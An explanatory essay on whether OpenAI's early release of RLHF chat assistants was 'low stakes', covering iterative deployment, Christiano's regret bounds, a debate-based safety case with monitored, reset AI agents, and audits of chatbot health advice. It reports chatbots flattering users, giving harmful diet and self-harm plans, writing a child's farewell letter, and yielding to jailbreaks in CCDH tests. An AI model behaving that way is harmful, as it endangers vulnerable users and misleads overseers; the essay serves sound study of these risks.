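# Was the early release of RLHF chat assistants low stakes?

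## Why did developers say early release was safe enough to learn from?

A chat assistant is a general-purpose conversational program. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude followed within a few months. All of them run on large language models, and developers trained most of them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Hundreds of millions of people have since used these assistants for homework, office work, health questions and companionship.

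OpenAI knew at launch that ChatGPT made mistakes. It defended the release by arguing that the models were still weak, so their mistakes would do little harm, and that the company and the wider world could learn from them before stronger models arrived. Critics dispute the claim that the harm would be small. Since 2022, users have reported dangerous advice and unhealthy attachment, families have brought lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to deaths, and competitors have rushed out their own products.

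### From next-word prediction to ChatGPT

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict how each passage continues. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) notes a drawback of this method, which is that the most likely next words are sometimes false. After pretraining alone, a model writes fluently but is a poor assistant. It may follow a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

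OpenAI (2022) described the remaining stages in the post that introduced ChatGPT. Human trainers wrote example dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. Trainers then gave feedback by ranking several alternative answers to the same message. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which scores an answer by how highly people would probably rank it. In the last step, the assistant wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the assistant towards higher scores. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

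RLHF rewards answers that people approve of, which are often but not always true and useful. OpenAI was fairly candid about this in its ChatGPT launch post. It said that there was no source of truth to check answers against during reinforcement learning, and that training the model to be more careful made it refuse questions it could have answered. Trainers also preferred long answers that looked thorough, which made the model wordy. OpenAI warned that ChatGPT would sometimes write convincing nonsense or go along with harmful requests. It did not list flattery, emotional dependence or what might happen to a distressed person over months of conversation.

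OpenAI called the release of ChatGPT a research preview. It was free to use, the interface had a form for reporting bad answers, and a contest offered up to $500 in credits for useful feedback. The underlying model had finished training in early 2022. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ChatGPT an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. Staff later told Will Douglas Heaven of *MIT Technology Review* that they had expected little from it. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at the company, described it as a more polished version of two-year-old technology and a way to fix flaws with the public's help.

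That release was wider than OpenAI's earlier ones. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) lists the precautions OpenAI took with GPT-3 and InstructGPT, the models from which ChatGPT descends. Both began as private betas with few users. OpenAI reviewed what customers planned to build, capped how much text they could generate and ran pilots before allowing riskier uses. By November, developers therefore had some experience with ChatGPT's close relatives, but the general public had almost none when it got access all at once.

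### Assistants, companion apps and scripted bots

The word "chatbot" covers products that work quite differently, and people often blame RLHF assistants for the failures of all of them.

A companion app, such as Replika or Character.AI, is built for relationships or role play. The company offers a persona, and users' attachment to that persona is much of what it sells. A scripted bot, like many customer-service and helpline bots, matches keywords or follows a decision tree to pick from replies that a person wrote in advance. It has not learned from human ratings. A chat assistant composes each reply afresh and will discuss nearly anything. These categories overlap in practice. A companion app can run on a language model that its makers tuned with human feedback, a user can ask ChatGPT to play a lover, and an operator can add a language model to a scripted bot.

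In May 2023 the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus told a US Senate subcommittee about a person's suicide in which a chatbot seemed to have played a role. According to Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, the system was an open-source language model, which Marcus did not name. Such a case is a reason to worry about giving vulnerable people access to language models, but it is weak evidence about ChatGPT, because ChatGPT's developer had trained it to refuse some requests and could change it centrally after a complaint. Even when ChatGPT does harm, RLHF may not be the cause, since the fault may lie in pretraining or in the design of the product.

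### The early-release argument

OpenAI never set the argument out as a list, but its statements over several years fit together like this:

1. Developers cannot foresee a model's important failures by testing it in-house.
2. Use by real people brings those failures to light.
3. While models are weak, the failures do little damage.
4. What developers and society learn from weak models still holds for stronger ones.

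If all four are true, a developer is better off releasing a series of gradually stronger models, and fixing each as it goes, than perfecting a powerful one in private. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Aleksander Madry, who led the company's work on catastrophic risk, defined it in a statement to the Senate as the careful deployment of successively more powerful systems. He credited it with much of what OpenAI understood about safety.

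The March 2022 post provides the best evidence that real use reveals problems that testing misses. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation written with GPT-3 and malicious software written with Codex, its programming model. It stopped hundreds of people who were misusing GPT-3, but many of them were doing something else, such as promoting dubious medical products or role-playing racist fantasies. As a precaution, OpenAI had also limited the length of outputs because earlier propaganda campaigns relied on long articles, but a pilot study later found that the limits made little difference to rule-breaking.

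This evidence is good but limited. OpenAI gathered it from a restricted service with quotas and reviews, so it supports learning from a small number of users equally well. It also mostly concerns customers who broke the rules. A person who asks an honest question and trusts a bad answer breaks no rule and may never report anything.

OpenAI offered much less support for the claim that weak models do little harm when they fail. The claim is partly right, since a model that cannot plan an attack on a power grid will not carry one out, and a company can patch or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. But a model's weakness doesn't limit how many people consult it or how much they believe it, and a less capable model may well give more bad advice about medication. Altman's answer at the 2023 hearing was that users were fairly sophisticated and knew to check what they were told, though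 he worried that they would check less as the models improved. If so, the harm from a mistake depends on users' habits as well as on the model's capability, and a more accurate model's remaining errors can do more harm because users trust it more.

Some lessons from early releases clearly apply to later models, such as how to detect spam or run a reporting system, but others may stop applying when a new training method or product feature changes how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledged this limit in 2025, when it described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

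### How OpenAI put it, from 2023 to 2026

The best-known version of this argument appeared in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to AGI (artificial general intelligence, its term for systems generally smarter than humans) was safer than a sudden one, because deploying weaker versions first would give the world more than one attempt to get it right. People and governments would have time to see what the technology did, regulate it, and work out what they wanted "while the stakes are relatively low".

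In that sentence, the low stakes are those of a public debate about how society should use AI. OpenAI was not yet claiming that chatbots would do only minor harm to their users. The stakes were "relatively" low compared with those of a future system that might endanger everyone, and much ordinary harm is small by that measure. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano used "low-stakes" in a different, technical sense, to describe a setting in which no small number of a system's decisions matters much.

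In April 2023 OpenAI said that there was "a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and that it released new systems gradually, to a steadily broadening group. This is a fair description of the release of GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for more than six months and then offered to paying subscribers, but it fits ChatGPT's debut less well.

Altman made the case at the Senate hearing that May. Senator Christopher Coons asked how OpenAI decided that a model was safe enough to release. Altman replied that building a very powerful system in secret and then releasing it all at once would go badly, and that the company wanted people to gain experience with AI while it was "relatively weak and deeply imperfect". He said each release first had to meet a safety standard. At the same hearing, Marcus proposed something between secrecy and open release. He wanted independent scientists to examine systems, and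 a safety review like the one the US Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines, before a company introduced a product to a hundred million people.

That proposal is hard to answer from the four premises alone. They support contact with real users at some point, but they do not settle how many users there should be at the start or whether an outsider should review the model first. Altman did not oppose outside control in principle. At the same hearing, he endorsed independent audits and a licensing agency for powerful models, though neither existed when ChatGPT came out.

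By March 2025 OpenAI was using the argument to explain its own history. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap but now sees a continuous series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is sudden, it says, the only way to practice is to treat today's systems with more caution than their power seems to warrant, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It says that if progress is continuous, developers learn to handle the next model by working with the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The current text describes the earlier caution as "outsized", while a previous version, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, used the blunter word "disproportionate".

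Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and co-written the March 2022 post, objected within days. Beatrice Nolan reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025) that he accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2's release. The Decoder summarised his argument in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He said that releasing GPT-2 in stages was already iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed OpenAI's caution given what was known in 2019. Brundage is right, because a slow, staged release is consistent with all four premises, and GPT-2 turning out to be fairly harmless does not show that checking was a mistake. Treating caution and learning as incompatible makes the fast release of ChatGPT look like the only way to learn, which OpenAI's own record with GPT-3 contradicts.

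A month later, on 11 April 2025, Altman made the argument most briefly in an interview with Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conference. When Anderson asked about departures from OpenAI's safety staff, Altman pointed to the company's track record. Anderson replied that the track record was beside the point if the danger was a much more powerful future system. Altman agreed that the stakes rise as systems become more powerful, but said that the way to learn to build safe systems was to deploy them and get feedback "while the stakes are relatively low", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI*. In this version, the phrase does cover the failures themselves. Matthew Raine, whose family has sued OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his son's death, responded to it by asking "low stakes for who?" in his Senate testimony, *Examining the Harm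 of AI Chatbots* (2025).

In the same interview, Altman said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At that scale, a failure that affects one user in a million each week affects 500 people. He also described a new memory feature that would let the model learn about a person over a lifetime. The number of users and the memory feature both affect how much harm the model's mistakes can do, though neither makes it more capable of catastrophe.

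OpenAI has kept to the strategy of iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Our principles*, updated in April 2026, calls the strategy "long-held" and makes the broader claim that society must come to terms with each new level of AI capability in turn.

### The condition OpenAI set itself

In the February 2023 statement, OpenAI wrote that the balance of benefits and harms from deployment could shift, and that it would then significantly change its plans for continuous deployment. Its examples of such harms were empowering malicious actors, causing social and economic disruption, and "accelerating an unsafe race".

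OpenAI deserves credit for naming the race in advance, but the clause has no threshold. OpenAI did not say how it would measure a race or weigh one against the benefits. It also left the judgement to itself, though elsewhere in the same document it called for independent audits before release and public standards on when to withdraw a model. Within three months, Marcus told senators at a hearing that the condition was coming true because OpenAI's rapid releases were pressing Google's parent company to hurry out products too, according to Zakrzewski, Lima and Oremus in *CEO behind ChatGPT warns Congress AI could cause 'harm to the world'* (2023). At the same hearing, Altman said the releases would continue.

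OpenAI later described what a change of plan might look like. In 2025 it mentioned testing in secure settings, restricting a model to trusted users, or releasing tools that an AI had developed instead of the AI itself. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification for OpenAI's business* reports that the company's 2026 principles allow for periods when it would work with governments and other developers to solve a safety problem before going further.

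In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model's hacking abilities had reached the "critical" level in the company's safety framework. It also paused some other model work. Altman commented that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outran safety, Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). So OpenAI acted on its promise to change course, at least in this case. The reasons Axios gave were cyber risk and signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with the goals a model's developers intended. Axios did not list injuries to individual users or the race as reasons.

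### Christiano's defence of RLHF research

Christiano helped to develop RLHF and defends that research, not the ChatGPT launch, though readers sometimes confuse the two. He left OpenAI at the start of 2021, nearly two years before the release.

Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023) gives several reasons for having done that research. He argued that researchers need to get simple methods working before they can make progress on harder problems, and that they learn more about how a method fails by building and studying it than by arguing about it. He also noted that more ambitious proposals, in which AI systems help people judge answers too difficult to judge unaided, use the same machinery. He then addressed the objection that RLHF made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF's commercial effect was still small, that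 cruder techniques did nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway.

A commenter argued to Christiano that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had built a product for ordinary users, made it very easy to reach, and surprised a public that had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought a model trained only on good example dialogues would have had much the same effect. He wrote that it was reasonable to think the release "a really destructive decision by OpenAI", though he did not say he held that view himself, and he rejected the commenter's estimate of how much investment the release had caused.

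When Bing Chat began to behave erratically in February 2023, some commenters in the thread guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. One took its problems as a sign of how much RLHF had done to make ChatGPT fit for public use. Another suspected poor training data. If the first guess is right, RLHF made early release less dangerous and, for the same reason, commercially possible.

The one reason Christiano shares with OpenAI is the belief that people can learn things from building real systems that they cannot learn from theory. Most of that learning can happen in a laboratory or with paid testers. Someone could agree with him about the value of studying RLHF in 2019 and still think that OpenAI should have shown ChatGPT to a few thousand people in 2022 and waited before releasing it more widely.

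## What does "low stakes" mean, and how can it be tested?

Altman did not define the phrase when he spoke of "relatively low" stakes at TED in 2025. Earlier in the same interview he had named the big risks as he saw them: bioterrorism, cyberattacks and self-improving models that people lose control of. Many people who worry about AI, he said, have in mind disinformation or models saying things they don't like, according to The Singju Post. Bad advice to a distressed person doesn't fit well into either group. Whether it counts as a high-stakes failure depends on what "low stakes" means, and it could mean at least five things:

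1. No catastrophe is possible, because the model is too weak to cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control.
2. No single error matters much.
3. People can undo the errors.
4. Developers correct the errors before they add up.
5. The total harm is small beside the benefit.

A release can pass some of these and fail others, as three invented assistants show.

| What the assistant does | Catastrophe impossible? | Each error minor? | Errors reversible? | Corrected in time? | Harm small beside benefit? |
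|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalculates restaurant tips for a week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Slightly slants its answers about an election for two years | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Hard to say |
| Helps millions, but contributes to one death before a repair three days later | Yes | No | No | Mostly | Probably |

Two people could look at the last of these, agree on every fact, and still disagree about whether the stakes were low.

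European law already treats these as separate matters. Article 7 of the EU AI Act lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the law's high-risk category. The list has separate entries for how widely the system is used, how intense the harm could be and how many people it could reach, whether those people are vulnerable, how easily the outcome could be reversed, and how large the benefit is. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easy to reverse, even if, for example, someone whose health was damaged by a chatbot later recovers. The criteria don't settle whether a general-purpose chatbot is high-risk.

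### Christiano's low-stakes setting

Christiano gave "low stakes" a technical definition in a 2021 essay on low-stakes alignment. A situation is low stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. This rules out systems that can quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training. If a system starts to misbehave, developers must be able to change its behaviour by retraining it before anything irreversible happens.

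Christiano wanted to isolate the research problem of finding a good training objective. When mistakes do little harm, developers don't have to foresee every tricky situation. They can train on the ones that come up and accept some bad decisions while the model adapts. The application to chat assistants below goes beyond his essay, which did not offer the definition as a safety test for consumer products.

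His formal version treats a deployment as a sequence of decisions. At step t the system receives an input and produces an output y. U[t](y) stands for the expected value of the future if the system gives that output and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Three quantities matter:

- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most that U[t] can differ between any two outputs, or in other words the most that one decision can change the outcome.
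- k is the latency, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to step t in time for the decision at step t + k.
- T is the total number of decisions.

The system meets the low-stakes goal if it produces at most O(ρk√T) less total value than an aligned system would, where O means "up to a constant multiple". Computer scientists call this shortfall regret.

The bound is attractive because it grows with the square root of the number of decisions, T. √T is 1,000 after a million decisions and 10,000 after a hundred million. A hundred times as many decisions therefore allow only ten times as much regret, so the regret allowed per decision falls to a tenth. If the model keeps learning, its early mistakes become a small share of all its decisions.

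That only helps if ρk is small. ρk is the damage the system could do if every decision before the next retraining went as badly as possible. If ρk is about as large as everything at stake, the bound permits a total loss, and there may be no later decisions to average over. Suppose a good decision is worth v on average, so the total value at stake is vT. The bound is then ρk/(v√T) as a fraction of that value, which is small only when T is much larger than (ρk/v)². If the worst decision loses a hundred times the value of a good one and developers retrain every thousand decisions, ρk/v is 100,000, and the bound guarantees nothing useful until the system has made well over ten billion decisions.

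Mathematicians can prove a bound of this kind for convex problems, roughly those where a training algorithm that keeps going downhill always reaches the lowest point. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the proof doesn't apply. Christiano acknowledged this and gave informal reasons to expect similar behaviour anyway.

The bound may also overstate the effect of delay. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems, where losses can follow any pattern, but only adds to it in stochastic problems, where losses come from a fixed distribution. For the adversarial case, *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives an optimal bound in which delay adds the square root of the total delay. If feedback on every decision arrives k steps late, the total delay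 is kT and the extra regret is about √(kT), which is much less than k√T when k is large. This result assumes a learner that picks repeatedly from a fixed list of options, so it applies only loosely to a language model.

The contrast between the two kinds of problem seems relevant to chatbots. New users arrive, and companies change the model and add features, so users may suffer from slow repairs repeatedly. They would suffer from a slow repair only once if the same sort of people kept bringing the same problems to the same model.

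### Can one injury make the stakes high?

ρ depends on the worst decision, however rare it is. If a single conversation can contribute to a death, ρ is at least as large as that loss, even if nearly every other conversation is about recipes.

Christiano's earlier work supports this strict reading. His 2016 essay *Learning with catastrophes* defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example was a self-driving car that speeds up in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. That example has only one victim, whereas most arguments about AI use "catastrophe" to mean mass death.

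Taken literally, though, this standard would also make cars, swimming pools and most medicines high-stakes. People accept those because the benefits are large, or because drivers and patients know roughly what they are risking. So a death linked to a chatbot shows that a single error can matter a great deal, but not, on its own, that the release was a mistake.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) show how much work it can take to make a deployment low-stakes in Christiano's sense. They describe a hypothetical AI research agent at an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre. A second copy of the model answers developers' questions but can't run code, and the company logs and monitors those conversations.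 Neither copy handles questions that depend on value judgements. Buhl and colleagues then ask how many bad actions the agent would need to take to cause an unacceptable outcome, and whether it could take that many before the reset.

A public chat assistant has almost none of these limits. It will talk to anyone about nearly anything, including value judgements, and a memory feature lets one conversation affect the next. Z also depends on the outcome being considered. A 2022 chatbot trying to end civilisation could not have done it with any number of bad answers. For harm to one vulnerable user, Z might be one answer about medication, or several hundred affectionate messages, none of which would alarm a reviewer who read it by itself.

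### Counting conversations instead of days

Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, so that their guarantee holds even if the system is working against its makers. That assumption is too pessimistic for early ChatGPT, which wasn't trying to cause as much harm as possible in every conversation. A fairer estimate of the harm keeps k but replaces the worst case with an average, multiplying the failure rate by the number of conversations before the repair.

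Suppose, using invented numbers, that an assistant holds a million conversations a day and that one in a million ends in grave harm that a better answer would have prevented. On average, one person a day is gravely harmed. If the company repairs the fault after 3 days, k is 3 million and the expected number of victims is 3. With the same model but a repair time of 300 days, k is 300 million and the expected number is 300.

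| Conversations a day | Days until repair | k | Expected grave harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 3 million | 3 |
| 1 million | 3 | 3 million | 3 |
| 1 million | 300 | 300 million | 300 |
| 100 million | 3 | 300 million | 300 |

Because k counts decisions, a wider release raises it even if the company repairs faults just as quickly. A small service that takes most of a year to fix a fault does as much damage as one a hundred times larger that takes three days. If the million-a-day service doubles every hundred days while a fault goes unrepaired for 300 days, the fault produces about 1,000 grave harms instead of 300. Altman told the TED audience that ChatGPT's user numbers were "growing very rapidly".

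Engineers have long recognized that even a tiny failure rate produces many failures over millions of uses, and *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) applies this point to AI. A defender of early release can accept this and answer that the benefits grow too. Three hundred victims in 300 million conversations is the same rate as three in 3 million, so by this reasoning, if the small service was worth having, the large one is as well.

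A bigger release doesn't worsen the ratio of harm to benefit, but the answer leaves out the option of starting small and growing after the fault is fixed. Suppose the company notices the fault as soon as it harms someone and then needs 30 days to fix it. On average, the first case comes after a million conversations, which takes one day for the service with a million conversations a day and a hundred days for the one with 10,000. The large service finds the fault much sooner, but each service has harmed one person by the time it finds the fault. During the repair, the large service harms about 30 more people, while the small one probably harms nobody, since its expected number is 0.3.

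The small release can also do harm, because everyone outside the trial goes without the assistant for months. If it is good at, say, encouraging people to see a doctor, some of them may suffer without it. A company can also run a large release and withdraw the model as soon as it finds a serious fault, but this option is valuable only if the company actually uses it.

### Harm that developers cannot see or score

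In these examples the company notices the harm and recognises it as harm. Christiano's argument depends on the same assumption. He supposes that developers have a perfect objective, meaning they can value every output correctly, but he admits that nobody can do this, partly because some consequences take years to appear.

Rare failures are hard to find before release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A test of a thousand conversations has about a one in a thousand chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a million. This is good evidence for OpenAI's view that laboratory testing has limits.

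The same paper also describes a partial solution. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in ten thousand attempts, and developers can estimate that probability without waiting for it to happen. Jones and colleagues measured such probabilities for a small set of queries and used the highest ones to predict the risk in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their predictions about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method was published more than two years after ChatGPT's launch, and it works only for behaviour that testers have thought to look for. Still, it lets developers learn about some rare failures before they release a model.

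Failure rates also depend on who is asking. In an experiment reported in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), a language model reworded each harmful query in 25 ways while keeping its meaning. The rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A failure rate of one in a million is therefore an average over the ways people write, and it can rise if different people start using the model, even if the model itself doesn't change.

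Scoring is the harder problem, in my reading of the mathematics below, because speed doesn't solve it.

 Buhl and colleagues give a version of the bound that allows for imperfect scoring:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

Here ε′ is the share of cases in which the system still makes mistakes after the best training the scoring allows. The new term grows in proportion to T. With a hundred times as many decisions, regret from delay can be ten times as large, but regret from bad scoring can be a hundred times as large, so the average loss per decision never falls below roughly ρε′. Retraining more often reduces k but doesn't change this term.

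Buhl and colleagues argue that random scoring errors should average out over training, so the concern is systematic errors, such as a tendency to reward claims that play on people's biases or emotions. RLHF is exposed to these errors because its training signal is human approval. If people like an answer that flatters but harms them, the developer records a success, and retraining faster on that data could make the problem worse. The people harmed most may also be the least likely to complain.

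### Release as an experiment on the public

The argument for early release has respectable precedents outside AI. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do to society. By the time they know, it is often too entrenched to change. Van de Poel argues that trying harder to predict the effects has limited value, and proposes introducing the technology gradually, watching what happens and adjusting. OpenAI's iterative deployment is essentially the same approach.

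But van de Poel treats such a release as an experiment on people and derives sixteen conditions for it from medical research ethics. The experimenters should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks. They should monitor the results, be able and willing to stop, contain the risks where they reasonably can, and scale up deliberately. The subjects should know about the experiment and be able to leave it. The experimenters should exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or ensure that they particularly benefit. Those responsible should reverse any harm or, if they can't, compensate for it. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment.

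*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies this framework to AI at work, and it suits chat assistants fairly well too.

*Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* cites van de Poel's observation that people often use a technology in ways its engineers didn't expect, which was certainly true of ChatGPT. The November 2022 launch met some of these conditions but not others. OpenAI could change or withdraw the model, and users could stop whenever they liked and had some warning of its faults. But opening it to everyone at once was hardly a deliberate scaling up, and no public body approved it.

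Van de Poel requires experimenters to have good reason to expect some social benefit, but not to show in advance that the benefits outweigh the risks. He thinks nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to make that comparison. If he is right, OpenAI could not have known in 2022 that the total harm would be small compared with the benefit. It could only have made a reasonable bet that it would be, and limited the harm in case it was wrong.

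### What the evidence has to show

Each of the five meanings needs its own evidence.

- **Catastrophe.** The release passes if the models of the time lacked the ability to cause mass death or take control from people. The fact that neither happened is weaker evidence than knowledge of what the models could do. Indirect routes count as well, such as a race that leads to dangerous systems later.
- **Single errors.** The release fails if one conversation, or one person's history of conversations, contributed to a grave injury that would probably not have happened otherwise. A death that follows a conversation is not enough. In *Learning with catastrophes*, the system must have made a terrible decision in a situation that people had a right to expect it to handle, and the same requirement is sensible here.
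- **Reversibility.** The release passes if the people it harmed could get back what they lost. A refund or a corrected document may be enough for a false answer about a bill, but nothing comparable exists for a death.
- **Correction.** The evidence should cover how many conversations took place between a failure's first appearance and its repair, as well as how many days, and whether the repair held in later models. It should also show whether the developer could see the harm, and whether its training data counted the harmful answers as good ones.
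- **Balance.** The comparison should be with a realistic counterfactual, such as a later release or a smaller one, because hardly anyone proposed never releasing chat assistants at all. Who bore the harm matters too, since the people who benefited may have been different people.

Hindsight can distort these judgements. Großmann notes that negligence law judges an action by what was knowable at the time, and that a bad outcome does not by itself prove a bad decision. OpenAI foresaw the failures listed in its launch post, but it's less clear how much it could have known in 2022 about months-long attachments to a chatbot. Once a company has a well-documented case, it can no longer claim that it didn't know similar ones could happen.

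## How often did early assistants give harmful health, eating-disorder or self-harm advice?

Ayers, Zhu and colleagues (2023) reported one of the first outside tests of ChatGPT in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Responses to Public Health Questions*. On 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after the launch, they sent it 23 short requests for help with addiction, violence, mental health and physical complaints, each in a fresh session. Two of the researchers rated 21 of the 23 answers as evidence-based. The two that fell short were about a sore foot and a heart attack in progress. When a request disclosed suicidal intent, ChatGPT urged the person to talk to someone and gave crisis line numbers. Only five answers referred the person to a specific service.

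In an earlier study, Siri, Alexa and other voice assistants had recognised 5% of the same addiction questions, so ChatGPT was a big improvement for someone who openly asked for help. But Ayers and colleagues asked only 23 questions, and the confidence interval for the share of evidence-based answers is wide, from 71% to 98%. Their questions were also all of the kind people ask when they want to get better. Later audits tested requests for help with things that would hurt the person asking.

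### Eating disorders

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a campaign group that wants governments to regulate online platforms and AI. In June 2023 its researchers wrote 20 prompts, drawing on eating-disorder research and on what people post in eating-disorder forums, and gave them to ChatGPT, Bard and Snapchat's My AI. They then repeated the prompts with jailbreaks, which are added instructions, often an elaborate fictional scenario, that lead a model to disregard its safety training. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI and Eating Disorders* (2023) gives these counts of harmful answers:

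| | ChatGPT | Bard | My AI | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| With jailbreaks | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 40 of 60 (67%) |

CCDH's headline figure of 41% combines both rows with pictures from image generators. The figure for assistants that were simply asked is 23%. Twenty prompts per product are too few to compare ChatGPT and Bard with much confidence.

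My AI, a consumer product, refused all 20 plain requests in mid-2023, so the technology of the time could have prevented ChatGPT's and Bard's failures on them. The same caution may have led My AI to refuse harmless questions too, but CCDH did not test for that.

Of the harmful answers, 94% came with a warning that the content might be dangerous and advice to see a professional. This probably doesn't help much, because someone with an eating disorder who asks for an extreme diet has often heard the warning already and still gets the diet. CCDH also found members of an eating-disorder forum with over 500,000 users sharing AI-generated diet plans, including one from ChatGPT, so at least some real users wanted this material.

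### Was Tessa an AI assistant?

The best-known eating-disorder failure of 2023 involved a different sort of chatbot, Tessa, on the website of the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA). A team that included the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft built it as a scripted bot because, as she told reporters, AI wasn't ready for these patients. *AI is not even close to being ready to replace humans* reports that a study of more than 700 volunteers suggested the program helped, at least in the short term. NEDA put Tessa on its site in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out, according to VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm*.

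Later in 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that wrote new replies with generative AI. Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had told the association and it would not have agreed. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports both accounts.

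In spring 2023 NEDA decided to close its helpline, which people had staffed for more than 20 years, and promoted the chatbot Tessa as a resource. Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in late May. It gave her weight-loss targets and told her to cut calories, which is standard dieting advice but risky for the people it was meant to serve. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

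Tessa was a scripted bot when researchers tested it, but by the time it failed it combined scripted and generative responses. NEDA blamed the failure on the generative part. Michigan Public does not name the model behind that part or describe its training, so the case is poor evidence about RLHF. The scripted part is also disputed. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder charity complained that Tessa sorted snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones. Rauws said this wording was prewritten, and Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

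Tessa is better evidence about the risks of upgrading a chatbot. A company replaced part of a tested program with an untested one, and the charity whose name was on the service says it didn't know. About 2,500 people had used Tessa. According to Gizmodo, Maxwell pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell how many of them had received advice like hers.

### Teenagers and questions about suicide

CCDH ran a larger test in mid-2025. Its researchers opened ChatGPT accounts for three invented 13-year-olds: a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight, and a boy curious about alcohol and drugs. ChatGPT accepted the birthdates they entered without asking for evidence of parental consent. The researchers sent 20 prompts from each account, in conversations of up to two hours, and labelled an answer harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour. GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT at the time, gave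 harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts. Two of the three accounts received a harmful answer within two minutes.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate then sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's programming interface (API), which gives software direct access to the model. Its report *Fake Friend* (2025) counts 638 harmful answers out of 1,200, or 53%. All of them came from 36 of the prompts, which works out to an average of about 18 harmful answers in 20 tries for each of those prompts. Pre-release testing tends to miss rare lapses, but anyone who tried one of these 36 prompts once or twice would probably have seen the problem.

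The 53% figure warrants some caution. CCDH's own staff labelled the responses, with a second researcher checking, and used a broad definition of harm. Some of the 60 prompts are open requests for dangerous information, but others are questions a school health lesson might cover. Few prompts include an age, so in most of the bulk test the model had no indication that the user was supposed to be a child.

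The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations. Its story, which PBS carried as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), says that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalised plans. ChatGPT also wrote a farewell letter to a child's parents, which counts as a failure even under a narrow definition of harm.

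Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, had done a narrower study of questions about suicide. Experts graded 30 questions by the level of risk if a user asked them, from requests for statistics to requests for information that could help someone die. In October 2024 the team used cloud services to ask GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each question 100 times, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. The researchers classed the resulting 9,000 answers as direct or indirect.

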